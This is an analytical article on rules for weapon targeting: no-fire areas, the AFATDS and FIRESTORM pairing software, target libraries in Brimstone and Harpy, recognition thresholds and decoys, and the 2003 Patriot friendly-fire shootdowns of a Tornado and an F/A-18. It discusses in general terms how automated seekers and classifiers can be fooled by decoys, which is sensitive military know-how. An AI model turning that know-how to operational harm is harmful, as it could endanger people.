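The restrictive measures include the no-fire area, into which nobody may fire unless the headquarters that set it up approves the individual mission. Friendly troops attacked by an enemy inside the area may also fire back, using the minimum force needed to defend themselves. A restrictive fire area is milder, setting particular restrictions that nobody may exceed without coordinating with the headquarters that imposed them.

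A no-fire area prohibits the effects of fire as well as the fire itself. If the blast from weapons A, B, C and E would reach a hospital inside the area, the same rule excludes all four, including the one that arrived after the commander drew the boundary. This is an advantage over banning weapons by name, but it doesn't protect places that nobody has marked. The Joint Chiefs require staff to review the no-strike list (the military's register of protected places) and turn it into suitable measures on the map, and warn that failing to do so may lead to civilian deaths.

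Where no special measure applies, the default depends on whose area the target is in. Units can generally fire within their own boundaries without close coordination, but they normally have to coordinate before firing into a neighbor's area. A single military force can therefore use both defaults at once.

### Checks in AFATDS

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the Army first fielded in 1996, applies some of these rules in software. A manager at Raytheon, its developer, calls it a "rules-based expert system" in an article from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. It recommends engagements by following rules that people have written.

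*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes how AFATDS was meant to handle a typical case. An intelligence system reports an enemy missile. AFATDS checks the list of high-payoff targets, those whose loss would most help the operation, and pairs the target with a weapon. It also checks the proposed attack against the restrictive measures. In this case the path of the Army's own missile would cross an air corridor, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen.

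The operator can accept the mission despite the warning, and the software then sends a request to an Army liaison team at the air operations center. If an operator there approves it, the mission goes to the firing unit. The software thus refers violations to a human, much like the "graylist" in computer security, so that a useful attack is not lost because of a corridor that happens to be empty.

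Hughes adds that the best version of the process would need no operator at the corps headquarters that first receives the target, though he doesn't suggest removing the liaison team's decision. Even so, the plan shows how a human check can shrink to cases that trigger a warning. Those warnings depend on what people have entered into the system. AFATDS could detect the conflict between the missile's path and the air corridor only because the liaison team had entered the corridor beforehand.

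### FIRESTORM and Project Convergence

In 2020 the Army tested a newer program, FIRESTORM, at Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), FIRESTORM recommended a weapon for each target based on the terrain, the available weapons, their proximity, the number of other threats and other factors. It also kept several weapons from firing at the same target unnecessarily. This fits the assignment problem, in which a second shot at a target usually achieves less than the first.

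In one demonstration, satellite images went to another AI program, Prometheus, which identified a target. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon, operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometers away. Identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the shell's flight. Army officials said the systems together had cut the time from detecting a target to ordering an attack from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network.

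Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes a similar demonstration in which a human became involved only after FIRESTORM had recommended a howitzer. A commander then decided to strike. Ross Coffman, the general who promoted the program, told C4ISRNET that the technology to remove the human existed but that the Army would not do so for life-and-death decisions.

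These demonstrations are good evidence that software can recommend pairings quickly, but they provide little evidence of how well it handles prohibitions. The factors C4ISRNET lists do not include civilian harm, though the list is incomplete. FIRESTORM was also experimental at the time and lacked the status and regular funding of an official Army acquisition program.

### Pairing software in 2025 and 2026

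The Army is developing the Artillery Execution Suite, or AXS, to completely replace AFATDS, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end to end fires thread*. AXS is part of a wider set of software called Next Generation Command and Control. In a live artillery exercise in Colorado in September 2025, soldiers used a test version of AXS to gather information about a target, pass it along the chain and hit the target (Breaking Defense, 2025).

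Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* adds that Palantir software tracked the targets in that exercise and allocated resources to each one. This sounds like weapon-target pairing, although "resources" might also include sensors. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that AXS could not yet calculate all the missions the Army required.

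*Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Army considered the wider system ready to expand. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army announced contracts worth $93.6 million with nine companies to build applications for it. These reports show that the Army is investing in the system, but they don't show that it has handed the choice of weapons to AI.

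Public accounts generally describe a person as part of the process. Soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division have connected AXS to a data platform that uses AI. In the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*, a fire direction officer works out whether, when and how to attack. The Army has also assessed Fire Weaver, a system from the Israeli company Rafael. Defense Mirror's *U.S. Army Assesses Rafael’s AI-Enabled Fire Weaver Sensor-to-Shooter System* says it pairs weapons and targets by preset rules under the commander's control, with a human "on the loop". That phrase usually means that a person supervises and can intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each shot.

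Other tools help prepare for a pairing. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, describes three of them in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). TITAN, an intelligence ground station, can combine radar detections with other evidence into a recommendation, and ASTARTE warns firing units about conflicts in the airspace. Maven ranks possible targets and can present them to operators for validation or pass them to fire-control systems. People may still operate those systems, so passing them a target doesn't necessarily mean firing without approval.

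Ezekannagha also explains why speed is attractive. Radar can calculate where an enemy artillery shell came from, but the gun may soon move. A rocket takes about a minute to reach a target 50 kilometers away. Checking the target, clearing the airspace, getting approval and sending the order take another one or two minutes at best. The radar gives only the firing position, not what surrounds it, so a quick response could propose an attack in a restricted area, and the Army most wants to shorten the steps that might catch this mistake.

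How much an approval step helps also depends on what the operator sees. If the screen shows only the highest-scoring weapon, rejecting it works like adding one entry to a deny-list. In the four-weapon example, an operator who rejects A would see B, and one who then rejects B would see C. Each rejection takes time, and after two of them a tired or hurried operator might well accept C without learning that D was available. A screen that showed all four weapons with their expected harm would let the operator choose D straight away.

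## Target libraries in Brimstone, Harpy and newer drones

Some missiles and drones choose their targets after launch, when there may be no officer watching who could check the target first. A target library is then the main limit on what they attack. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) counted 49 weapon systems that could attack without a person's direct involvement. Most of these protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Weapons that go out and search for targets are rarer. They include Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, and Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto radars.

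### From search area to attack

The details differ between weapons, but the sequence is roughly the same:

1. Before launch, people load the target profiles and set other limits, such as the search area, the altitude and how long the weapon may search.
2. The weapon flies to the area and switches on its seeker, the sensor that looks for targets.
3. Software compares each sensor return with the stored profiles and scores how closely it matches them.
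4. If a score is above a set threshold, the weapon attacks. If several objects qualify, it follows priority rules that people wrote in advance.
5. If nothing qualifies, the weapon goes on searching. When its time or fuel runs out, it carries out its fallback, which is usually to destroy itself.

A weapon with a target library ignores everything that doesn't match a stored profile, and it can't learn new profiles in flight. Many profiles are simple. Software often recognizes tanks by shape and height, and submarines by sound. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile uses more detailed profiles. Its operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, which the missile uses to identify a ship's class. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of attacking a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero. Any such figure depends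 on how close a match the missile requires and which ships are nearby.

### Thresholds and rare targets

Two tanks of the same model never produce exactly the same radar return, because the viewing angle, the weather and the equipment on the hull all affect it. The weapon therefore has to accept returns that are merely close to the profile, and somebody has to decide how close. The table uses invented figures for a weapon that hunts tanks. Tanks score higher than other vehicles on average, but the two groups overlap. (Both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages three standard deviations apart.)

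| Threshold | Tanks missed | Other vehicles accepted | Share of matches that are tanks, if half of all vehicles are tanks | Share of matches that are tanks, if 1 vehicle in 50 is a tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 16% | 86% | 11% |
| Medium | 7% | 7% | 93% | 21% |
| High | 16% | 2% | 98% | 46% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 91% |

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The last two columns differ only because the mix of vehicles in the area differs. Suppose a weapon with the high threshold checks 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are tanks. It accepts about 17 of the tanks and about 20 of the 980 other vehicles, so a match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If 500 of the 1,000 were tanks, it would accept 420 tanks and 10 other vehicles. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false acceptance rate of 2% for a weapon even if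 more than half of its matches near a town would be wrong.

If the tanks have already left, every match is wrong. A weapon that checks 100 civilian vehicles, with an independent 2% chance of mistaking each one for a tank, has an 87% chance of finding something to attack. With a 0.1% chance per vehicle, that falls to about 10%. This is a good reason to limit how long a weapon may search, since a longer search usually means checking more vehicles.

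A searching weapon also has the advantage that it can look at the same vehicle again. With the very high threshold, a weapon that gets three independent looks at each vehicle will accept 87.5% of the tanks and only about 0.3% of the other vehicles. Both figures are better than those for one look with the high threshold. In practice the looks won't be fully independent, since a truck that resembles a tank on one pass will probably resemble it on the next. Still, a drone that can circle for hours can be much more selective than a weapon that gets only one look.

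These rates also vary with weather and background. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review which found that target recognition works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the background is more cluttered, so a threshold that works well in a desert may be much too low in a village.

### Why Brimstone got a laser

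The Royal Air Force wanted Brimstone for a war against Soviet tank columns. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, the RAF chose the missile mainly to protect aircraft and their crews. Pilots could fire from a distance and turn away while the missile found a tank by itself. Development took so long that Brimstone entered service only in 2005. Its short-wavelength radar works through smoke, fog and dust, and the missile reportedly attacks only armored vehicles and rejects buses, cars and buildings.

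In tests in California in 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, which included tanks, self-propelled guns and armored personnel carriers. That hit rate is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the target library, because pilots had designated the targets and Think Defence mentions no civilian vehicles among them. If there were none, the tests can't show how often the missile would accept a civilian vehicle as a target.

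The RAF was by then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the original missile was nearly useless. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the rules of engagement as the main reason. They required a person to watch the target until impact, so the RAF could not fire a missile and rely on it to select a target. The article adds that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

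That comparison is consistent with the report that Brimstone can reject buses, because a radar may be able to tell a bus from a tank but not from a pickup. The insurgents drove pickups, so the existing library excluded most of the targets the RAF wanted to attack. An entry wide enough to include pickups would also have included school buses, and no threshold can prevent that if the sensor barely registers the difference between them.

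Lake recounts in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that in 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a weapon that kept a person involved and could hit fast-moving targets under restrictive rules. MBDA, the manufacturer, added a laser seeker and new software to existing missiles. Somebody points a laser at the chosen target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The new version flew its first operational mission in December 2008. The change cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

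In laser mode, a person chooses the target instead of relying on the library. This solves the problem with pickups and lets the RAF attack buildings and other things that a radar library could hardly describe. More importantly, that person can consider the surroundings. In July 2011 a Libyan government tank sheltered from air attack in an alley in a town, and a single laser-capable Brimstone destroyed it without damaging nearby buildings. The tank would have matched the original library entry, but whether to fire into the alley depended on the buildings, the people in them and the size of the warhead.

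A target profile describes an object, but whether an attack is acceptable depends in large part on the circumstances. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records an example from the House of Lords. A drone detects an enemy armored unit with its vehicles close together in the open, without camouflage, and their crews a few hundred meters away. Intelligence has already suggested that the enemy forces may be losing cohesion. An officer would probably suspect that these soldiers had stopped fighting, but every vehicle would still match its target profile.

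Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems couldn't detect whether civilians were near a target, and that only one, a retired South Korean sentry robot, could recognize a gesture of surrender (raised arms). With weapons like Brimstone, the operator is supposed to judge beforehand whether the search area contains civilians or friendly forces.

On September 15, 2011, two RAF Tornado jets fired 24 Brimstones at a large group of armored vehicles that NATO had already located near Sebha, Libya, using radar to guide each missile to a separate vehicle. According to the British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), this was the first use of the technique in combat. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably destroyed others. The conditions were about as favorable as possible for a target library, because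 people had already found many real targets.

Brimstone's reported success rate in Libya was 98%, from more than 120 missiles. But the RAF had fired all the earlier missiles singly, with laser guidance, so the figure mostly measures how reliably Brimstone hits a target that a person has marked.

MBDA (2025) still advertises the radar-only mode, alongside a laser mode for stationary targets and a combined mode for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said that Brimstone 3, the latest version, had clearance to fly on Protector, a remotely piloted drone. Its crew could therefore have both a target library and a laser available, and the rules of engagement would determine which they may rely on.

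### Harpy

Harpy's library contains radar signals instead of radar images of vehicles. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a typical mission. The crew programs a route to a patrol area, where the drone can search for several hours. When it detects a suspicious radar, it compares the signal with its library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically and explodes just above the antenna. If the radar switches off first, the drone can abandon the dive and keep circling. If it never finds a target, it destroys itself over a place the crew chose beforehand.

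This kind of entry is fairly safe in one respect, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defense radar. CEPA, an American policy institute, considers Harpy predictable because it attacks only within an area and a range of frequencies that a person has selected. But CEPA acknowledges a risk to bystanders. The seeker detects only the radar, so it cannot distinguish a radar next to an apartment block from one in a field.

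False rejections also do less harm with Harpy than with most weapons. If an enemy crew escapes by switching off their radar, they can't use it to aim at aircraft in the meantime, which is much of what the attacker wanted. An air force can therefore keep the library entries narrow without losing much.

*HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes the drone as "fully autonomous" and claims unmatched success in combat and more than 40 years of operational experience. The 40-year figure is hard to reconcile with Boulanin and Verbruggen, who date the first weapons of this type to the late 1980s. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, consider it unclear whether anybody has ever fielded systems such as Harpy in an autonomous mode.

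There is better evidence that Harop, a later relative with a camera, has been used in combat, but not that it was used in its autonomous mode. Azerbaijan used it in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in control. During fighting in May 2025, India announced that it had neutralized an air-defense system in the Pakistani city of Lahore but did not say how, according to The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims*. Pakistan reported finding Harop debris, while an Indian news agency reported that the drones were Harpys, according to Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*. Press clippings collected by DRDO (2025), India's defense research agency, cite official sources as saying that Harops struck air defenses in Lahore and Karachi.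 Harop can home in on a radar by itself or follow an operator's instructions, so even this account does not show whether the targets were chosen using a library.

Advertising can also make a list sound much wider than it is. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a smaller drone that automatically searches for and engages "targets of all types", which, taken literally, would hardly be an allow-list. But in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) cite a report that the drone attacks by itself only when it homes in on a radar, and that a person guides it when it uses its camera. They also warn that nobody outside the armed forces can be sure which advertised features are in use.

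### Radars that are not on file

Harpy can match only signals that somebody has recorded or predicted. Older analog radars operated on fixed frequencies, so an air force that had recorded one could expect to recognize it again. Newer digital radars can use software to change their waveforms, the patterns of the signals they send out, including frequency and pulse timing. An enemy could keep some waveforms unused until a war begins, and a drone that attacks only close matches to its library would then fly past the radars using them.

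Aircraft that jam radars have the same difficulty. They identify a radar from a database and apply a jamming technique prepared for it. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked companies for ways to deal with radars whose behavior nobody knew in advance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar*. Its program, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, aimed to produce responses to new radars automatically and in real time. DARPA expected the problem to get worse because future radars would be able to sense their surroundings and adapt their signals. BAE Systems announced in *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) that it would build a prototype.

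Such a system first separates the unfamiliar signal from the friendly, neutral and hostile signals around it. It then works out what threat the radar poses and devises a response, as AFCEA explains. An allow-list would ignore a signal that isn't on file, but this system responds to it. That seems sensible for a jammer, because jamming the wrong radar for a minute usually does only slight, temporary harm. It would be reckless for a drone with a warhead, because the unfamiliar signal might come from a weather radar or from the drone's own side. A wide category can be deadly to friendly forces, as the Patriot air-defense system's category for enemy missiles was in 2003.

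The more conservative approach is to keep the library and update it faster. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the US wing now tests and deploys waveforms faster. But RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* concludes that, against the most advanced threats, systems have to evaluate the situation and reprogram themselves within seconds to minutes. Staff could not properly review new entries at that speed, so the library would still be an allow-list in form, but software would be writing it during the battle.

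### Decoys

An enemy can also build something that matches an entry, such as a dummy tank with metal reflectors or a cheap transmitter that copies a radar's waveform. Changing the threshold helps very little against a good copy. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 80 decoys that score as well as the tanks. One match in five will be a tank, whatever the threshold, and raising it will make the weapon reject more of both.

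The designers can instead add a feature that the decoy lacks, such as engine heat. The enemy may respond by putting a heater in the decoy, which is a nearest unblocked strategy found by the enemy. Each added feature makes decoys more expensive, but it also narrows the library entry, so a real tank whose engine has gone cold overnight may no longer match.

Israel used decoy drones together with radar-homing missiles against air defenses in its 1982 war in Lebanon, and Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Harpy grew out of that experience. They also point out that it is much easier for experimental drone swarms to perform well in a demonstration than against an intelligent opponent who uses decoys or false signals.

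A decoy usually only wastes a weapon. But an enemy could put a false radar on a hospital roof to draw an attack onto the people inside, and a seeker that detects only the radar signal would give no warning.

### Categories learned by neural networks

Engineers can write a profile by choosing which features count. A neural network instead learns its own features from many labeled images and stores them as numerical weights. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought this could help weapons distinguish a tank from a school bus, but in 2017 armed forces were still only experimenting with such networks, partly because nobody could be sure how one would react to something unlike its training images. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they examined: the Lancet-3, which Russia has used in Ukraine, and the Turkish Kargu-2.

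Small drones in Ukraine were already using computer vision to lock onto targets when CEPA surveyed the technology around the start of 2024. Locking on doesn't necessarily require a target library. If a pilot picks out a vehicle and the drone only follows it for the last part of the flight, the pilot's choice designates the target, as the laser does for Brimstone. A learned category serves as the target list only when the drone itself picks out the vehicle. The same drone may be able to do either, so it is hard to check claims about how one was actually used. A United Nations report suggested that Kargu-2 drones might have attacked people in Libya on their own in 2020, but the panel had no evidence of this, and the manufacturer says that an operator has to order each attack.

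An officer who reviews Harpy's library can read the frequency range in an entry and ask what else transmits in that range. Radar profiles of vehicles are harder to review this way, and a neural network contains almost nothing an officer could read. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue that users don't need to understand every detail of a weapon but do need to know what could trigger it. That is a reasonable minimum, but it is difficult to meet when a neural network has learned the target category.

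CEPA distinguishes between preset weapons, which are predictable, and weapons that keep learning, which may not be. A network that stops learning before launch falls between the two. It can give the same answer every time it receives the same image, but nobody can list in advance all the images it will classify as a tank.

People can still test a network whose target criteria they can't read. If it examines 3,000 randomly chosen civilian vehicles and accepts none of them, the testers can be about 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 0.1%. A network that passes might well be safer than a readable, hand-written profile that does worse. But the result applies only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test. It may not hold for a tractor under a camouflage net, or for any vehicle in snow if the test was done without it.

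The result is also a poor guide to what an opponent could achieve. An opponent who captures a drone can test thousands of paint patterns and dummy vehicles on its network and keep those that cause errors.

The usual remedy is to retrain the network on the new tricks. Retraining can shift the boundary of every category the network has learned, including those that worked well before, so the testers would have to repeat the whole test after each update. Adding a radar's signature to Harpy's library, by contrast, leaves the other entries unchanged.

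## The 2003 Patriot shootdown: a permitted category drawn too wide

Air-defense commanders can change a crew's default with a two-word order. The U.S. Army's air and missile defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), defines three of these orders, which it calls weapons control statuses.

| Status | What a unit may fire at | An aircraft nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | Permitted |
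| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | Forbidden |
| Weapons hold | Only what it must stop in self-defense, or what a higher authority orders it to attack | Forbidden, unless one of these applies |

Weapons free is a deny-list of friendly aircraft. Its literal wording doesn't exempt neutral airliners, although the law of war still protects them. Weapons tight, the normal status, is an allow-list of hostile targets, and weapons hold cuts that list to almost nothing. A commander can set different statuses for different blocks of airspace or types of aircraft, such as weapons free for drones where no friendly drones are flying.

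The definition of hostile determines how much stricter weapons tight is than weapons free. The manual lets commanders declare an aircraft hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture or doesn't give the right friendly identification code. If a missing code were enough by itself, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would be no safer under weapons tight than under weapons free.

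Under all three statuses, even weapons hold, a crew may fire in self-defense, so someone has to decide what an attack looks like on a radar screen. In March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a US Army crew firing in self-defense shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The crew operated Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as Harpy does. The allow-list therefore had two main entries, and neither was meant to include airplanes.

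The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the March 22 shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the jet and their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system electronically requested identification and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

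The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the RAF's board of inquiry found that the rules themselves, and the category they relied on, were part of the problem. Patriot's software recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

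The board named seven other contributory factors:

- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defense at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.
- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.
- The battery was operating "autonomously", which here means without direct links to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw less of the air traffic around it.
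- Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes into the battery's equipment.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.
- The instructions to aircrews about flying without working identification equipment were misleading.

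The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A drone that can circle benefits from a second look in the same way. But it is hard for a crew to wait when they believe a missile is a minute away.

### An exemption that depended on a transponder

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or an aircraft sends out a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The reply exempts the aircraft from attack, so IFF works as a deny-list that aircraft join by replying. A friendly aircraft whose transponder fails drops off the list without anybody deciding to remove it. A weapon that spares only the ambulances it recognizes has the same weakness.

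IFF has five modes, which can work together or alone. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Throughout the encounter, the Patriot battery could send requests in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but it had no Mode 1 codes, perhaps because its poor communications made them hard to receive.

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started and found it working. The navigator later checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

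The board judged that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. That is true if the Tornado could still have replied in Mode 1. If the power failure had silenced the whole transponder, loading the codes would have made no difference. Having two modes gives less protection if they share a power supply, because one failure can disable both.

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, and so, presumably, would a category narrow enough to exclude the Tornado's descent. Both lists had to fail for the accident to happen, which becomes more likely when thousands of aircraft are flying. Suppose that one friendly flight in 1,000 looks like an anti-radiation missile, and that the transponder fails, independently, on one flight in 50. Both would then happen on one flight in 50,000. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so on these invented figures the expected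 loss is 0.8 aircraft. Narrowing the category so that a tenth as many friendly flights matched it would reduce that to 0.08, as would making transponder failures ten times rarer.

The official accounts differ in emphasis. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board also listed the failed transponder as a factor, but listed the breadth of the category first. The board's emphasis seems more useful to designers, because some transponders will always fail, and a category that is safe only when every friendly aircraft's transponder works is too wide for crowded airspace.

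### What a narrower category would have missed

A category fitted to Iraq's known anti-radiation missiles would probably have missed a type that Iraq had bought in secret, and it might have missed a known type that Iraq had modified or launched in an unfamiliar way. A missile outside the category could then have reached the radar, killed soldiers, and left nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles.

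Whether that risk was worth taking depends on how many such missiles Iraq was likely to fire. Suppose the wide category covers 95% of them and the narrow one 75%, and count a destroyed radar as equal to a lost aircraft. With the narrow category, one more missile in five gets through. It still does less harm as long as Iraq fires fewer than five anti-radiation missiles for every friendly aircraft that only the wide category would shoot down. The Defense Science Board mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, so in hindsight the narrow category looks clearly better. Planners didn't know this beforehand, but they knew the coalition would have far more aircraft in the air than Iraq, and anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft.

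The war also showed the danger of relying too much on the expected threat. Patriot stopped all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, although the board calls the ninth success only probable. But American and Kuwaiti defenses apparently failed to detect or intercept four of the five cruise missiles that Iraq fired, according to an analysis by Dennis Gormley summarized in the Wilson Quarterly's *A Chink in the Armor*. One came very close to a US Marine camp, and another hit just outside a large shopping mall in Kuwait.

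These misses happened because the cruise missiles flew low, where radar operators found them hard to tell apart from friendly helicopters and airplanes. The misses are therefore not direct evidence against a narrower category for anti-radiation missiles. But they do show that protecting friendly aircraft can mean missing enemy missiles, since a category wide enough to catch every low-flying missile would also have included much of the coalition's own air traffic.

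A battery that suspects an anti-radiation missile may also be able to switch off its radar instead of firing, which leaves the missile with no signal to follow. This doesn't always work, since some missiles can continue toward the radar's last known position, and the battery can't see ballistic missiles while the radar is off. Still, when the match is doubtful, switching off could be better than firing, because a crew that is wrong loses a minute of coverage instead of killing two friendly aircrew.

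### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The system could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and helped the Army study the accidents.

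The new precaution failed within two weeks. On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. Patriot missiles shot down one of them and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the cause conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was under attack itself. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command center ordered two launches.

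In Hawley's account, the missile on the screen was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at the command center ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

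Hawley's account explains how a jet could pass for a much faster ballistic missile, which the official summary does not. But Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and had reason to see the accident as confirmation. In either account, tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved White, because the system had matched the jet to a different entry.

That entry was supposed to be one of the safer ones. A ballistic missile has a distinctive path, and the Army's manual recommends basing the rules for engaging it on that path. If Hawley is right, the false track matched the entry even though no missile existed. Narrow criteria offer little protection when the data are wrong. IFF doesn't help much either, because a false track has no transponder and so, like an enemy, gives no reply.

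The reports that reassured the operators would have been good evidence only if they had been independent of each other, because two batteries with the same software and the same kind of radar can make the same mistake.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, but it found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. (There was also a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had taken for an enemy one.)

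Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Hawley mentions other warnings, including anecdotal reports that Patriot came close to hitting friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar incidents in later tests.

The board also found that air-defense systems shared much less information than people assumed. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. If a battery could have seen where other units were tracking the Tornado, it would have had another way to recognize the aircraft.

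The remaining shortfall was a poor match between Patriot and the war. The system was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. The system was extremely reliable by that measure, but the two errors made up 18% of its 11 engagements. As with a weapon that hunts for rare tanks, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of engagements.

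Hawley traces part of this mismatch to the origin of automatic mode. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit and a warhead that got through could destroy a city. Patriot used the same logic in crowded lower airspace. Nobody had adapted the worldwide criteria for anti-radiation missiles to the place where the battery would use them, either.

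The board recommended repairing Mode 4, connecting the systems better and giving operators more control. It also called for safe return corridors, which would exempt aircraft from attack based on their location. A corridor protects a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, provided that the pilot stays inside it and the Patriot crew knows where it is. The Tornado was already following the published speeds and heights for its return, so a corridor that the crew also had to respect might well have saved it. However, an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

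### What changed afterward

The quickest and most drastic change came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements. After the F/A-18 was lost, it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This rule was stricter than weapons hold. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a request, so in effect the order took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop. The absence of further accidents is weak evidence that the rule was a good one, because the batteries couldn't hit friendly aircraft without firing.

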